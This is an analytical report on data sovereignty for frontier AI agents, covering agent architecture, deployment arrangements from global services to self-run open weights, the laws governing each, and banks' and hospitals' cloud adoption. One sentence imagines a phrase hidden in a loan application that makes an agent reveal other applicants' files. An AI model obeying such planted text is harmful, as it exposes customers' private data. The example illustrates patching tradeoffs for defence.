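# Data sovereignty and where frontier AI agents will run

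## Where an AI agent can run, and who controls it there

Data sovereignty is control over data by its owner and the owner's home jurisdiction, including protection from foreign orders and cut-offs. It has become a practical problem for AI users because most frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) come from a few American companies, or "labs", such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and customers usually reach them over the internet. A bank, hospital or ministry that wants to use one has to settle where the model will run and who will be able to read, demand or interrupt its work there. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and uses tools, files and other software to carry out a task. Agents make the problem harder because they open an organisation's records themselves instead of waiting for an employee to paste something in. Where a model runs also affects safety, because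 a lab can catch misuse only where it has some view of how people use the model.

### The parts of an agent

The Dutch bank ING has piloted an agent for mortgage applications that would normally need manual assessment. The agent analyses the application and suggests ways to move the case forward, and an employee makes the final decision. In an interview for *How ING is Using Agentic AI to Streamline Banking Operations* (Coeckelbergs, 2026), Thomas Geerinck, the group's chief data officer for retail banking, said the process handles salary slips, documents on the home and the collateral, and the applicant's risk profile. He also said that ING currently uses American models, is "quite dependent" on American providers for infrastructure too, and follows the European models but sees them struggling to keep up.

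Such an agent has five parts. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into an answer or an action. The loop is a fairly ordinary program that passes the task to the model, sends the next step the model outputs to the right piece of software, and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the task ends. In this case, the tools and files are the bank's document store and credit database. The logs record what happened.

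These parts can run in different places, except that inference must happen where the weights are, because a machine needs the weights in its memory to do it. Confidential computing, a hardware protection that keeps data or weights encrypted during use, can still stop the machine's operator from reading them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers first put the loop, the log and the agent's workspace in a single container. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their own private network then had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the loop themselves. The engineers later separated the three parts, so the loop can now call a workspace regardless of where it is.

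Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how a customer can use that split. Suppose the bank adopts it, and an employee asks the agent to check an applicant's income. Anthropic places the job in a queue, and a small program on the bank's own server picks it up. The model, which runs on Anthropic's side, requests the salary slips. The bank's server opens them and sends back the text. The model compares the figures with the application, requests the bank statements, and so on. The document store never leaves the bank, and the bank's firewall and audit rules apply to every step. But the contents of each page the agent opens go to Anthropic, because the model cannot work on text it has not received, and the transcript stays there until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* tells customers that sensitive files stay inside their perimeter. This is true of the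 files, but it is easy to misread as covering their contents too.

### Four concerns that people run together

When a bank's lawyers, security staff and operations managers object to an agent, they often have different concerns. Confidentiality is about who can read the data. Residency is about where the data is stored or processed, and a provider's data-residency guarantee names the country or region. Legal reach is about whose courts and agencies can demand the data. Continuity is about who can switch the service off.

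The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), a scoring scheme for the Commission's own cloud purchases, treats all four as distinct factors. Its criteria include whether only the customer controls the encryption keys, and whether storage and processing stay in Europe with no fallback elsewhere. They also cover how far the provider is exposed to foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and whether the service could keep running after a request to suspend it. Machado (2026) made a similar distinction in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech for the European Central Bank's bank-supervision arm, listing data confidentiality separately from vendor lock-in, operational resilience and exit strategies.

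A bank can satisfy one of these and fail the next. Residency alone has at least two meanings, storage within a region and inference within it. OpenAI's *Your data* lists ten regions where an eligible customer can have content stored, but the company offers inference inside the region in only three of them: the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. A Canadian bank that selects Canada has its content stored there, but the model may process its loan files elsewhere. Billing details, usage statistics and other "system data" can leave the region in every case.

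More than one state can have legal authority over a data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, sets out two grounds on which a state can claim authority: the conduct happens on its territory, or the company involved has its nationality. If an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt, Germany can claim authority because of the location, and the United States can claim it because of the company's nationality.

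Running the computation in-house can still leave data exposed. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on distributed inference, points out that a local installation may keep data in the country and under institutional control while the local machine's administrators can still read all of it. Encrypting network traffic does not prevent this, because the machine has to decrypt the data to process it. Data can also be exposed on its way to or from the machine. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that a conservation group running image recognition for wildlife cameras on its own computer still exposes every picture if the pictures arrive through a commercial mailbox. Similarly, a bank exposes its loan summaries if its in-house agent emails them through an outside mail provider.

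Contracts and encryption do less to protect continuity of service than to address other sovereignty concerns. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to deploy and run a system. A bank could hold all its encryption keys and prevail in every jurisdictional dispute, yet still lose its agent if the supplier stopped serving it.

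The vocabulary is not settled. Deloitte's *Responding to the new EU tech sovereignty package* notes that the EU's proposed legislation contains no single definition of tech sovereignty. *Sovereign AI* (2025) rightly distinguishes keeping data in a place from controlling it, but extends "true" AI sovereignty to chip fabrication. Almost no bank or country would meet that standard, so it is of little use for sorting the choices buyers face.

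### Six arrangements

Those choices come down to six. Four of them use a closed model, one whose weights the lab keeps secret.

In a global service, the customer reaches a closed model over the internet with no guarantee of where it runs. In a region-pinned service, a lab or a large cloud company runs the closed model inside an agreed region. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, calls this "jurisdiction-bounded inference" and rates it as already deployable but with uneven coverage. Anthropic's own setting, for example, offered only a choice between the United States and anywhere, and finer regional control was available through cloud platforms. In a sovereign cloud, the closed model runs in a cloud that operates under local legal control. In an on-premises deployment, the closed model runs on hardware at a site the customer controls. HSBC has an agreement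 of this type with the French lab Mistral and hosts Mistral's commercial models on its internal systems for uses that include analyzing document-heavy lending.

The other two use an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. A hosting company runs the model for the customer under hosted open weights, while the customer runs it on its own machines under self-run open weights. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for smaller companies, describes on-premises AI as keeping weights, inputs and outputs inside the company network and giving the company full control over updates. That description fits self-run open weights well, but it fits a closed model on premises only in part, because the lab still owns the weights and is the only source of new versions. Either kind of on-site model can be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network.

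The table gives the typical position in each arrangement. Individual contracts vary, particularly in the third and fourth rows.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who holds the data during the work | Who can cut access | Who can patch the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global service | The lab, or a cloud company acting for it | The lab or cloud company, in any country where it has machines | The lab or cloud company, at once; its home government, by an order to it | The lab, at any time |
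| Region-pinned service | The lab or cloud company, on machines in the region | The lab or cloud company, in the region; some account and usage data may leave | The lab or cloud company, at once; its home government, by an order to it | The lab, at any time |
| Sovereign cloud | The local operator, under the lab's licence and perhaps in encrypted form | The local operator | The operator, at once; the lab, by ending the licence or withholding new versions | The lab writes the patch and the operator installs it |
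| Closed model on premises | The customer's site has a copy, usually under licence and technical locks | The customer | The lab, by ending the licence or support; the speed depends on whether the machine must check in | The lab writes the patch and the customer installs it |
| Hosted open weights | The hosting company, and anyone else who downloads them | The hosting company | The hosting company, though the customer can take the same model to another host | The host or the customer; the developer can only publish a new version |
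| Self-run open weights | The customer | The customer | Nobody outside, short of physical or legal action against the site | The customer |

The last two columns move together because the control that lets a lab repair a model quickly also lets it withdraw the model quickly. A buyer who avoids the risk of quick withdrawal therefore gives up some of the ability to get quick repairs. Suppose someone discovers a phrase that, hidden in a loan application, makes the agent reveal other applicants' files. In a global service, the lab can repair the model for every customer overnight. At an air-gapped site, the repair has to wait until someone carries it in, and with open weights, no one can make users install it.

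The rows are not ranked by sovereignty. The Commission's scheme has five assurance levels, from 0 (exclusive control by parties outside the EU) to 4 (no critical dependency outside the EU). An American closed model in a French-run cloud cannot reach level 4, and on a strict reading, neither can an open-weight model on the bank's own American chips. The Commission gives supply chains the most weight in the overall score, 20%, and legal jurisdiction 10%, partly because its tender rules already cover the legal side.

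Buyers' labels can also be misleading, because a company may call a model its own while running it on someone else's computers. The ECB (2025) held 13 workshops with banks on their use of AI in credit scoring and fraud detection, and found that most had built the models in-house but tended to run them on a cloud provider's machines. Those were mostly not agents, but the same distinction between building a model and hosting it applies to agents.

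Two further choices apply to all six rows: where the tools run and how long logs are kept. The bank in the example kept its document store on its own servers while the model ran at the lab, but it could as easily run the model itself and keep its files in somebody else's cloud. OpenAI by default keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, and approved customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. In practice suppliers tie retention to region, although a customer could in principle combine any retention term with any region. OpenAI requires approval for special log controls before a customer can use a region outside the United States. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made 30-day retention a condition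 for business use of two of its strongest models. Agents further complicate the choice of retention term, because a long task needs a stored history to resume from after a crash.

### The quantity to forecast

The forecast gives the share of regulated organisations' agent work that will run in each of the six arrangements at the end of 2028. Regulated organisations are banks, insurers, hospitals, public bodies and others that handle data under a supervisor or a special law. Agent work means agents' tasks, each weighted by the time a skilled person would need for it. A task counts towards the arrangement where its inference happens, wherever the tools and logs are. A task that uses models in two arrangements counts partly towards each, so the six shares add up to 100%.

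No one publishes this number. The closest substitutes are spending and token counts, tokens being the fragments of text by which providers meter use. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper per token, so spending understates their share of the work. Token counts can overstate it, because a weaker open-weight model uses more tokens if it needs several attempts at a loan file.

Most of the available figures count organisations rather than the amount of agent work done in each place. Suppose ten banks of equal size each run an open-weight model on their own machines for their most sensitive 5% of tasks and send the other 95% to a region-pinned service. All ten would answer yes to a survey asking whether they run AI models on their own premises, although only 5% of the work is done there. Differences in size can distort the picture just as badly, since one very large bank may generate more agent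 work than fifty small ones but count as a single respondent.

In practice, organisations mix environments. SiliconANGLE's *How Europe's largest bank balances AI speed, sovereignty and model choice* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas has nearly 1,000 AI use cases under way and an internal platform that supplies language models to its businesses, and is also evaluating outside coding tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. IDC's *Dispelling the myth of a silver bullet in sovereign AI* (2026) notes that even a single use case can be split, with the model trained in one environment, documents retrieved in a second and the agent directed from a third. In the market-research firm's survey of more than 900 IT and business leaders, 55% said that sovereign cloud is or will be one part of a mixed strategy. The survey figure does not show how much of those organisations' agent work runs in sovereign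 clouds.

The evidence on the shares is therefore indirect. Laws and supervisory rules limit which arrangements an organisation may use, but don't determine which of those it will prefer. The history of cloud adoption shows how banks, insurers and hospitals handled a similar worry, though the databases they moved then could not act by themselves. Government arrangements, including classified networks, show what buyers do when continuity and secrecy matter more than cost. Surveys measure intentions, while usage records measure behaviour but omit machines that send no usage data, so they undercount the on-site arrangements in question. Product announcements show what a buyer can order, and comparisons of cost and capability show what a buyer gives up by choosing an open-weight model. Two episodes in 2026 come closest to a natural experiment. In June customers lost access to two Anthropic models,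 and over the summer the labs and their customers disagreed over keeping data for safety monitoring.

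## What laws and supervisors require

The main laws for banks, hospitals and public bodies do not require sensitive AI work to run on premises, despite a common claim in this market that they do. Rules for classified data, however, can require isolated machines. Most of the main laws allow all six arrangements, with conditions on some. A few rule out the global service or a cloud under American control, but a locally run cloud can satisfy those laws just as well as the customer's own server room.

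### Personal data leaving Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. A bank that sends an applicant's salary slip to a model in Virginia makes such a transfer and needs a legal basis for it. The simplest basis is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the destination protects personal data well enough. Without one, the bank can sign standard contractual clauses with the recipient.

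The EU's Court of Justice made both routes harder in July 2020 with its *Schrems II* judgment. It struck down the adequacy decision then in force for the United States because American surveillance law went too far and gave Europeans no proper remedy. The standard clauses survived, but exporters now had to check whether the destination's law would make them ineffective, and if so add safeguards or stop the transfer. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, examined some typical cases. It could not envisage any effective technical safeguard when a cloud provider needs unencrypted data and is in a country whose authorities have excessive access. Inference normally fits this description because the model processes unencrypted text. On a strict reading, exporters therefore could not send personal data to the global service.

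The European Commission reopened the route for sending personal data to the US in July 2023, when it adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, an adequacy decision for American companies that certify their compliance. The framework relies on a 2022 US presidential order that limits surveillance and sets up a review court. Those limits also protect data sent under standard contractual clauses. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by the French member of parliament Philippe Latombe in September 2025, and Latombe appealed. In its memorandum to the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Commission still treated the framework as part of existing law but noted that it does nothing about dependence on foreign providers. So the GDPR currently allows the global service, subject to conditions. I would not call that permission secure, because the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two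 earlier arrangements and a US president can revoke the order.

A region-pinned service avoids most of this problem, but regulators still treat remote access as a transfer. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly because staff in China could reach European users' data. An American lab also makes a transfer if its engineers in California can open logs in Frankfurt, and it needs a legal basis for that access.

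### The CLOUD Act

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 puts no duty on a European bank as a customer. Orders under it bind providers under American jurisdiction and cover any data in their possession, custody or control. Whether the Act applies therefore depends on who controls the data, regardless of where the model was developed. US authorities can use it to obtain customers' files from an American cloud company that hosts a French open-weight model in Paris. If a French operator runs an American model and the model's developer has no access to the data, the Act gives them no way to obtain customers' files through that developer. A European host with enough business in the United States may also come under the Act.

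Under the GDPR, however, a foreign order is not by itself grounds for transferring personal data, and the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data against unlawful foreign access. A provider that receives a foreign order can therefore face two incompatible duties, and its customer cannot know in advance which one it will break. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He added that this had not happened. This is a risk for buyers to weigh, but the GDPR does not by itself ban them from using American providers.

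### Banks and insurers under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is mainly about what happens when technology fails. A bank that uses an outside model as an ongoing service must enter the contract in a register that its supervisor can inspect. The contract has to list the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes the data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. If an agent that uses the model supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs a tested exit plan and the right to audit the supplier. DORA's preamble states that the law does not require data to be kept in the EU.

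The exit plan that DORA requires is harder to prepare for agents than for storage. Files stay the same when a bank changes storage providers, but a mortgage agent may treat the same loan file differently after a change of model, so the bank has to test the replacement before it needs it. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines is a natural candidate, because no supplier can withdraw it. This gives banks a reason to keep some capacity on site, but a standby system handles almost none of the agents' work, so it adds little to the share that runs on site.

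The largest suppliers also come under direct EU oversight. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities published their first list of critical suppliers. The 19 companies on it included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months for financial firms to keep using it. As a last resort, a national supervisor can order a bank to suspend its use of a critical supplier. This power applies to particular suppliers and doesn't in itself favour running systems on the bank's own premises.

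### American health records

An American hospital that uses an American AI lab has no foreign-law problem, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has no general rule on where data must be kept. A company that handles patient data for a hospital becomes its "business associate". The two must sign an agreement that limits how the company may use the data, requires it to report breaches and holds its subcontractors to the same terms. According to the US health department's cloud guidance, a company is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key to decrypt them. The same guidance permits storage abroad if the hospital accounts for the added risk, but some state Medicaid contracts forbid it.

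A hospital can send patient records to an AI lab only if the lab signs the agreement, but it can then use even the lab's global service. If the hospital runs the model itself and the vendor never sees patient records, it needs no agreement with the vendor. HIPAA's security rule still requires risk analysis, access controls and audit logs for the hospital's own machines, so most of the compliance work remains.

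### Two stricter regimes: France and China

SecNumCloud, a standard from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, goes further by restricting ownership. Under version 3.2, a provider must have its seat in the EU and must store and process customer data there. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the provider, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%. Any foreign supplier to the service must be technically unable to access the data.

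That excludes a cloud run by an American company, including its Paris region, but allows American technology. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software and obtained the qualification in December 2025. Each qualification covers a specific set of services, so a qualified cloud can still offer a model that its qualification doesn't cover.

Providers seek the SecNumCloud qualification voluntarily, but French government policy and a law of May 2024 require the state, as a buyer, to have this kind of protection for its particularly sensitive data. A ministry may also keep such data on the state's own machines. French banks have no general duty to use SecNumCloud.

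China has one of the strictest localisation regimes. Its Personal Information Protection Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and anyone handling personal data above a set volume, to store that data in mainland China. Under rules of March 2024, an organisation generally needs a state security assessment before it sends abroad "important data" or the sensitive data of more than 10,000 people in a year. Sensitive data includes health records and financial accounts. The law also forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A large Chinese hospital could therefore hardly run its agents on a global service, but it can use a domestic cloud because the law allows data to be stored anywhere in mainland China. The remaining options are mostly Chinese because OpenAI and Anthropic choose not to sell their models in mainland China, not because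 of the localisation rule.

### The EU proposal of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would bring a graded version of the French idea into EU law by creating four assurance levels for cloud services. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for these levels, which are separate from the five-level scheme the Commission already uses for its own purchases. The Act is part of a technological sovereignty package that also includes a second Chips Act and an open-source strategy.

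At level 1 the provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure and all customer data there, including metadata and usage data, unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. The provider assesses its own compliance. An American company's European subsidiary could qualify, but a service on OpenAI's current regional terms probably would not, because system data can leave the region.

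Level 2 adds an outside auditor. A provider under foreign control can still pass if it shows that it has prevented its home country from reading the data, disrupting the service or enforcing an embargo through it. It would presumably have to withstand an export-control order like the one behind the June withdrawal of two Anthropic models. Even then, data generated by the service must stay in the EU and cannot be used to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. For stored files, an American cloud company could point to encryption keys that only the customer holds. That argument is weaker for inference, where the company would have to rely on confidential computing or hand operations to a local operator.

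Level 3 excludes providers under foreign control and requires staff to be EU citizens. The Commission can approve countries for an exception, but only if they have no power to make a provider cut off service or to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would struggle to meet that condition. American software can still run at level 3 if a European company operates it, allows audits of security-relevant source code and has a plan for migrating away from it.

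At level 4, no foreign company may have effective control over the design, maintenance and evolution of the software. This seems to exclude a closed American model if a model counts as software, but the Act borrows a definition of software as computer code, and weights do not obviously fit it. Foreign open-weight models are even harder to classify, because the developer decides what the next version will be but cannot change the buyer's copy. The criteria do not cover hardware, so American chips would not matter here.

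The duties would fall on public buyers. Within one year of the Act's entry into force, member states would have to identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice and defence, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. Buyers for those activities could then buy only cloud services recognised at one of these levels. If the assessment required them to switch services, they would have at most 12 months to do so. All other public bodies would have to use level 1 services.

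Buyers could depart from this in exceptional cases. One ground is disproportionate cost, which the Act leaves undefined. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the law firm Eubelius contrasts this with another recent EU proposal, which presumes that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate, and expects competitors to bring challenges. Another ground will matter more for frontier AI. A buyer could go outside the recognised services if they cannot supply what it wants and no "adequate or reasonable" alternative exists. If a ministry wants an agent that only an American frontier model can run well, and the recognised clouds offer only weaker open-weight models, the ministry will argue that these are inadequate and the cloud providers will disagree. The Act does not specify how much worse a model must be to count as inadequate.

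The levels apply to cloud services, not to AI models as such. A model that a ministry licenses for its own servers is not a cloud service in the ordinary sense, so the levels would not apply to it. When public bodies buy innovative AI systems, they would have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem, but this criterion may not decide the award. Private banks and hospitals may choose to carry out similar risk assessments. The Commission could later make these assessments, along with measures to reduce the risks, compulsory in highly critical sectors, but Parliament or the Council could block that step.

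Critics call the proposal both too strict and too weak. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected on the day the proposal was published, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report with Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, expects the Act to preserve the status quo, partly because the public-order threshold is so restrictive. The second criticism seems more accurate, at least for AI, because foreign-owned providers can reach level 1 and perhaps level 2, and the exceptions are widest where European suppliers are weakest.

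The Act is still a proposal, and Parliament and the Council decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's summary of the file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Parliament held a first debate on the package on 16 June, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November, still lists the Act as legislation in progress. Connect Europe, the telecoms operators' association, welcomed the direction of Parliament's draft report but warned against extending mandatory requirements to private critical operators, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. That extension is the change to watch, since it could apply the requirements to banks and private hospitals.

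The timetable limits what the Act can do by the end of 2028, because it would apply only one year after entering into force. If it entered into force in July 2027, which would be fairly quick, it would apply from July 2028, and migrations that followed the first risk assessments could run until mid-2029. If negotiations lasted until the end of 2027, the Act would barely apply by the end of 2028. Buyers may well move before the law requires them to.

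### How cautiously organisations read the rules

An organisation's compliance department can treat "allowed under conditions" as "no", so legal texts alone don't show what it will approve. A compliance officer who approves a transfer that later proves unlawful will have to answer for it, while few people will ask about an agent the organisation didn't deploy. The fines can be large. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers to the United States that relied on standard contractual clauses. Supervisors add their own expectations. The European Central Bank's July 2025 guide on cloud outsourcing is not legally binding, but a bank that departs from it should expect to explain why.

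Caution can also lead a bank to choose a cloud service over its own machines. Someone has to write the transfer assessment, negotiate the audit clause and test the exit plan, and a large cloud company already has most of those documents prepared. A small hospital may find it much easier to justify a service from its existing supplier, restricted to one region, than a server that its own staff must secure. No statute will settle whether caution pushes organizations more toward the cloud or toward their own machines, and I don't know which effect is larger.

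The table shows how each regime treats each arrangement. The global service, the region-pinned service, the sovereign cloud and hosted open weights are never all forbidden by the same regime, so none of the regimes forces work on premises. The SecNumCloud row applies only where the French state requires that protection, and the last two rows describe duties proposed for public buyers, leaving out any exceptions.

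| Regime | Global service | Region-pinned service | Sovereign cloud | Closed model on premises | Hosted open weights | Self-run open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR transfer rules | Conditions | Conditions, if people abroad have access | Not addressed, if no data leaves | Not addressed, if no data leaves | Conditions, if the host or its staff are abroad | Not addressed, if no data leaves |
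| US CLOUD Act | Not addressed, but data in reach | Not addressed, but data in reach | Not addressed; data in reach if an American company controls it | Not addressed | Not addressed; data in reach if the host is American | Not addressed |
| DORA | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions, through internal risk rules |
| HIPAA | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions, mainly the security rule | Conditions | Conditions, through the security rule |
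| SecNumCloud | Forbids | Forbids, if the operator is American | Conditions | Not addressed | Conditions | Not addressed |
| China's localisation rules | Conditions: state security assessment above the thresholds | Not addressed, if the region is mainland China | Not addressed, if in mainland China | Not addressed, if in mainland China | Not addressed, if in mainland China | Not addressed, if in mainland China |
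| Proposed EU Act, level 1 | Forbids, unless the buyer requires otherwise | Conditions | Conditions | Not addressed | Conditions | Not addressed |
| Proposed EU Act, levels 2 to 4 | Forbids | Conditions at level 2; forbids American operators at level 4 and, without Commission approval of the US, at level 3 | Conditions; level 4 may exclude American models | Not addressed | Conditions | Not addressed |

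## How banks, insurers and hospitals moved to the cloud

Banks, insurers and hospitals faced a similar decision from about 2010, when they had to choose whether to keep their software and records on their own machines or run them on computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Their compliance departments had much the same worries then as now about secrecy, outages and foreign suppliers. Nearly all ended up using the cloud for something. It is harder to establish how much of their computing moved there, and published figures for the early 2020s range from 5% to 98% depending on what the survey counted.

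### Two ways of counting

In 2021 a Harris Poll survey for Google Cloud found that 83% of financial firms used some cloud services. The Cloud Security Alliance's *State of Financial Services in Cloud* (2023) put the figure at 98%. But an index by the consulting firm Accenture, reported in 2022, showed that only 12% of North American and 5% of European banking workloads were in the cloud. A workload is a program or group of programs that does one job, such as payroll or fraud scoring.

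The two surveys count organisations and the index counts work, so their figures are compatible. The same gap appears in the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Outsourcing register* (2024), which covers the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. At the end of 2022, 108 of the 109 banks used some cloud service and 103 used one for a critical function, but only about 15% of their 59,007 outsourcing contracts involved the cloud.

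American figures are similar. The U.S. Treasury's 2023 *Cloud Report* cites a 2021 American Bankers Association survey in which more than 90% of banks had at least some data, applications or operations in the cloud, but only 5% called their use mature. The report also cites Accenture's estimate that banks had moved an average of 8% of their workloads to the cloud.

Even surveys that count organisations can differ widely, because they define "using the cloud" differently. The Euro Banking Association's *The business relevance of cloud adoption* (2025), produced with Microsoft and Capgemini, bases its account of a rapid shift since 2021 on a Capgemini survey of 500 banking and insurance executives. In that survey, 91% of firms had started moving to the cloud by 2023, up from 37% in 2020. But an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey found 91% already using it in 2020, and measured against that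 figure, Capgemini's 2023 result shows no change. Most of these surveys also come from companies that sell cloud services or advice about them.

This forecast is about shares of work, so the number of organisations using the cloud is close to useless as a base rate. Nearly all of them were using some cloud services years ago, while most of the computing was still elsewhere. The share of workloads in the cloud is a much closer match, although it may count a small payroll program the same as the main ledger. The next best measure is the cloud's share of IT spending, which supervisors collect every year. It probably understates the cloud's share of computing, because IT budgets include the salaries of people who write software, wherever that software runs.

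### The record at the banks

The best data series on banks' cloud spending comes from a questionnaire that the ECB sends to the large euro-area banks each year. The answers are mostly the banks' own assessments. The ECB's *IT and cyber risk* for 2021 reports that cloud services made up 4.2% of banks' spending on IT outsourcing. Outsourcing was 47% of all IT spending, so the cloud's share of the total was about 2%. *IT and cyber risk* for 2022 reports that cloud spending rose 56%, reaching 6.7% of outsourcing and 3.1% of all IT spending. *IT and cybersecurity risks* (2024) reports that growth slowed to 21% in 2023, which took the cloud to 8.2% of outsourcing.

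The latest official figure is much higher than the earlier ones and inconsistent with them. Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, writes in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that cloud-related expenses rose from around 4% of banks' total IT budget in 2021 to 17% in 2025. The questionnaire implies half of that 4% for 2021.

| Large euro-area banks | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
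|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks using any cloud service | – | 108 of 109 | 107 | – |
| Cloud share of outsourcing contracts | – | about 15% | 20.6% | – |
| Cloud share of IT outsourcing spending | 4.2% | 6.7% | 8.2% | – |
| Cloud share of total IT spending, from the questionnaire | about 2% (calculated) | 3.1% | about 4% (calculated) | – |
| Cloud share of total IT budget, from Tuominen | around 4% | – | – | 17% |

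The figures may conflict because the 4% and the 17% are shares of outsourcing, not of total IT spending. In that case, the 2021 figures would agree, and the cloud would have accounted for about 8% of total IT spending in 2025. Its share would have doubled since 2023, which is fast but believable. If 17% is a share of the total and the definitions stayed the same, the cloud's share must have more than quadrupled in two years, just after a year when cloud spending grew by 21%. The ECB may also have changed its definitions, since DORA introduced new registers in 2025. Until someone reconciles the figures, a range of 8% to 17% is safer than either number.

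The number of cloud contracts at banks has grown faster than their cloud spending. The ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) shows that the cloud's share of contracts rose to 20.6% by the end of 2023, while the total number of contracts grew by 15%. These figures imply that the number of cloud contracts grew by about half in a year. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that average cloud spending per bank rose by only 13.5%, from €50.2 million to about €57 million. The spending figure covers only outside suppliers of critical functions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the new contracts were small.

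The move to the cloud continued despite worries about foreign suppliers. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, the share of critical IT contracts served from outside the EU rose from 22% to 27%. Companies with American parents received 50.2% of spending on the 30 largest outside suppliers, up from 45.5%. In its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), the ECB describes banks as heavily dependent on a handful of providers, many outside the EU. It plans to examine how well selected banks could cope if a major cloud provider failed, which implies that it expects banks to stay in the cloud.

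No comparable series exists for American banks, but JPMorgan Chase, the largest of them, has published its own progress. About half of its applications ran a large part of their work in the cloud in April 2024, and about 65% did by May 2025. These figures include the bank's private cloud, so they are not directly comparable with the much lower euro-area figures. A private cloud uses cloud software on machines reserved for one organisation, often in its own data centres. This report therefore counts part of JPMorgan's 65% as on premises. In Britain, more than 65% of financial firms relied on the same four providers for cloud infrastructure in 2020, according to official figures, which again count firms rather than the share of their work in the cloud.

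Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has asked businesses much the same question about cloud services since 2014. The share of firms buying them rose from 19% in 2014 to 41% in 2021 and 45% in 2023. The survey leaves out financial firms and hospitals, so it serves only as background. Most of the companies it covers have no special supervisor, yet they took nine years to add 26 percentage points on the easier of the two measures, so regulation can't be the only reason adoption is slow.

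### Insurers and hospitals

There is less data on insurers. In 2019 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, reported that 33% of the motor and health insurers in its survey used cloud computing and another 32% planned to within three years. The U.S. Department of the Treasury interviewed insurers a few years later. Some had moved the programs that change most often, such as websites and AI platforms, and left stable ones on the mainframe, the large central computer that many financial firms have used for decades. Others planned to move everything. Insurers operating in several countries tended to be further along in the United States than elsewhere, partly because of differences in regulation.

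Evidence on the move to the cloud is weakest for hospitals. The US government has good statistics on whether hospitals keep electronic records (96% of acute-care hospitals outside the federal system had a certified system by 2021), but these don't show whose machines hold the records. A 2014 survey by HIMSS Analytics, a health-technology research firm, found 83% of American healthcare providers using some cloud service, but like any count of organisations, this doesn't show how much each had moved. Hosting by software vendors makes the shift harder still to measure. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records systems in the United States, runs the software for many customers in its own data centres, so those records have left the hospital but haven't gone to Amazon or Microsoft.

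In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes insurance claims between hospitals and insurers. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the next month, and 94% reported financial damage while 74% reported direct effects on patient care. The attack showed how much hospitals depended on an outside company's systems, which already handled a great deal of patient data regardless of what hospitals kept in their own buildings.

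### What unlocked adoption

In most accounts, Capital One was the turning point for banks. *The New Major Cloud Adopters*, by the technology research firm Forrester, describes how the American bank shocked its industry in 2015 by committing fully to Amazon's cloud and arguing that the cloud could meet its stricter security needs. Most financial firms thought at the time that sharing machines with other customers lowered security, and banks such as Bank of America relied on private clouds. In 2019, a former Amazon employee exploited a badly configured firewall at Capital One and took data on about 100 million Americans, and a US regulator fined the bank $80 million. Capital One still closed the last of its eight data centres in 2020, and the breach did not reverse the move to the cloud elsewhere.

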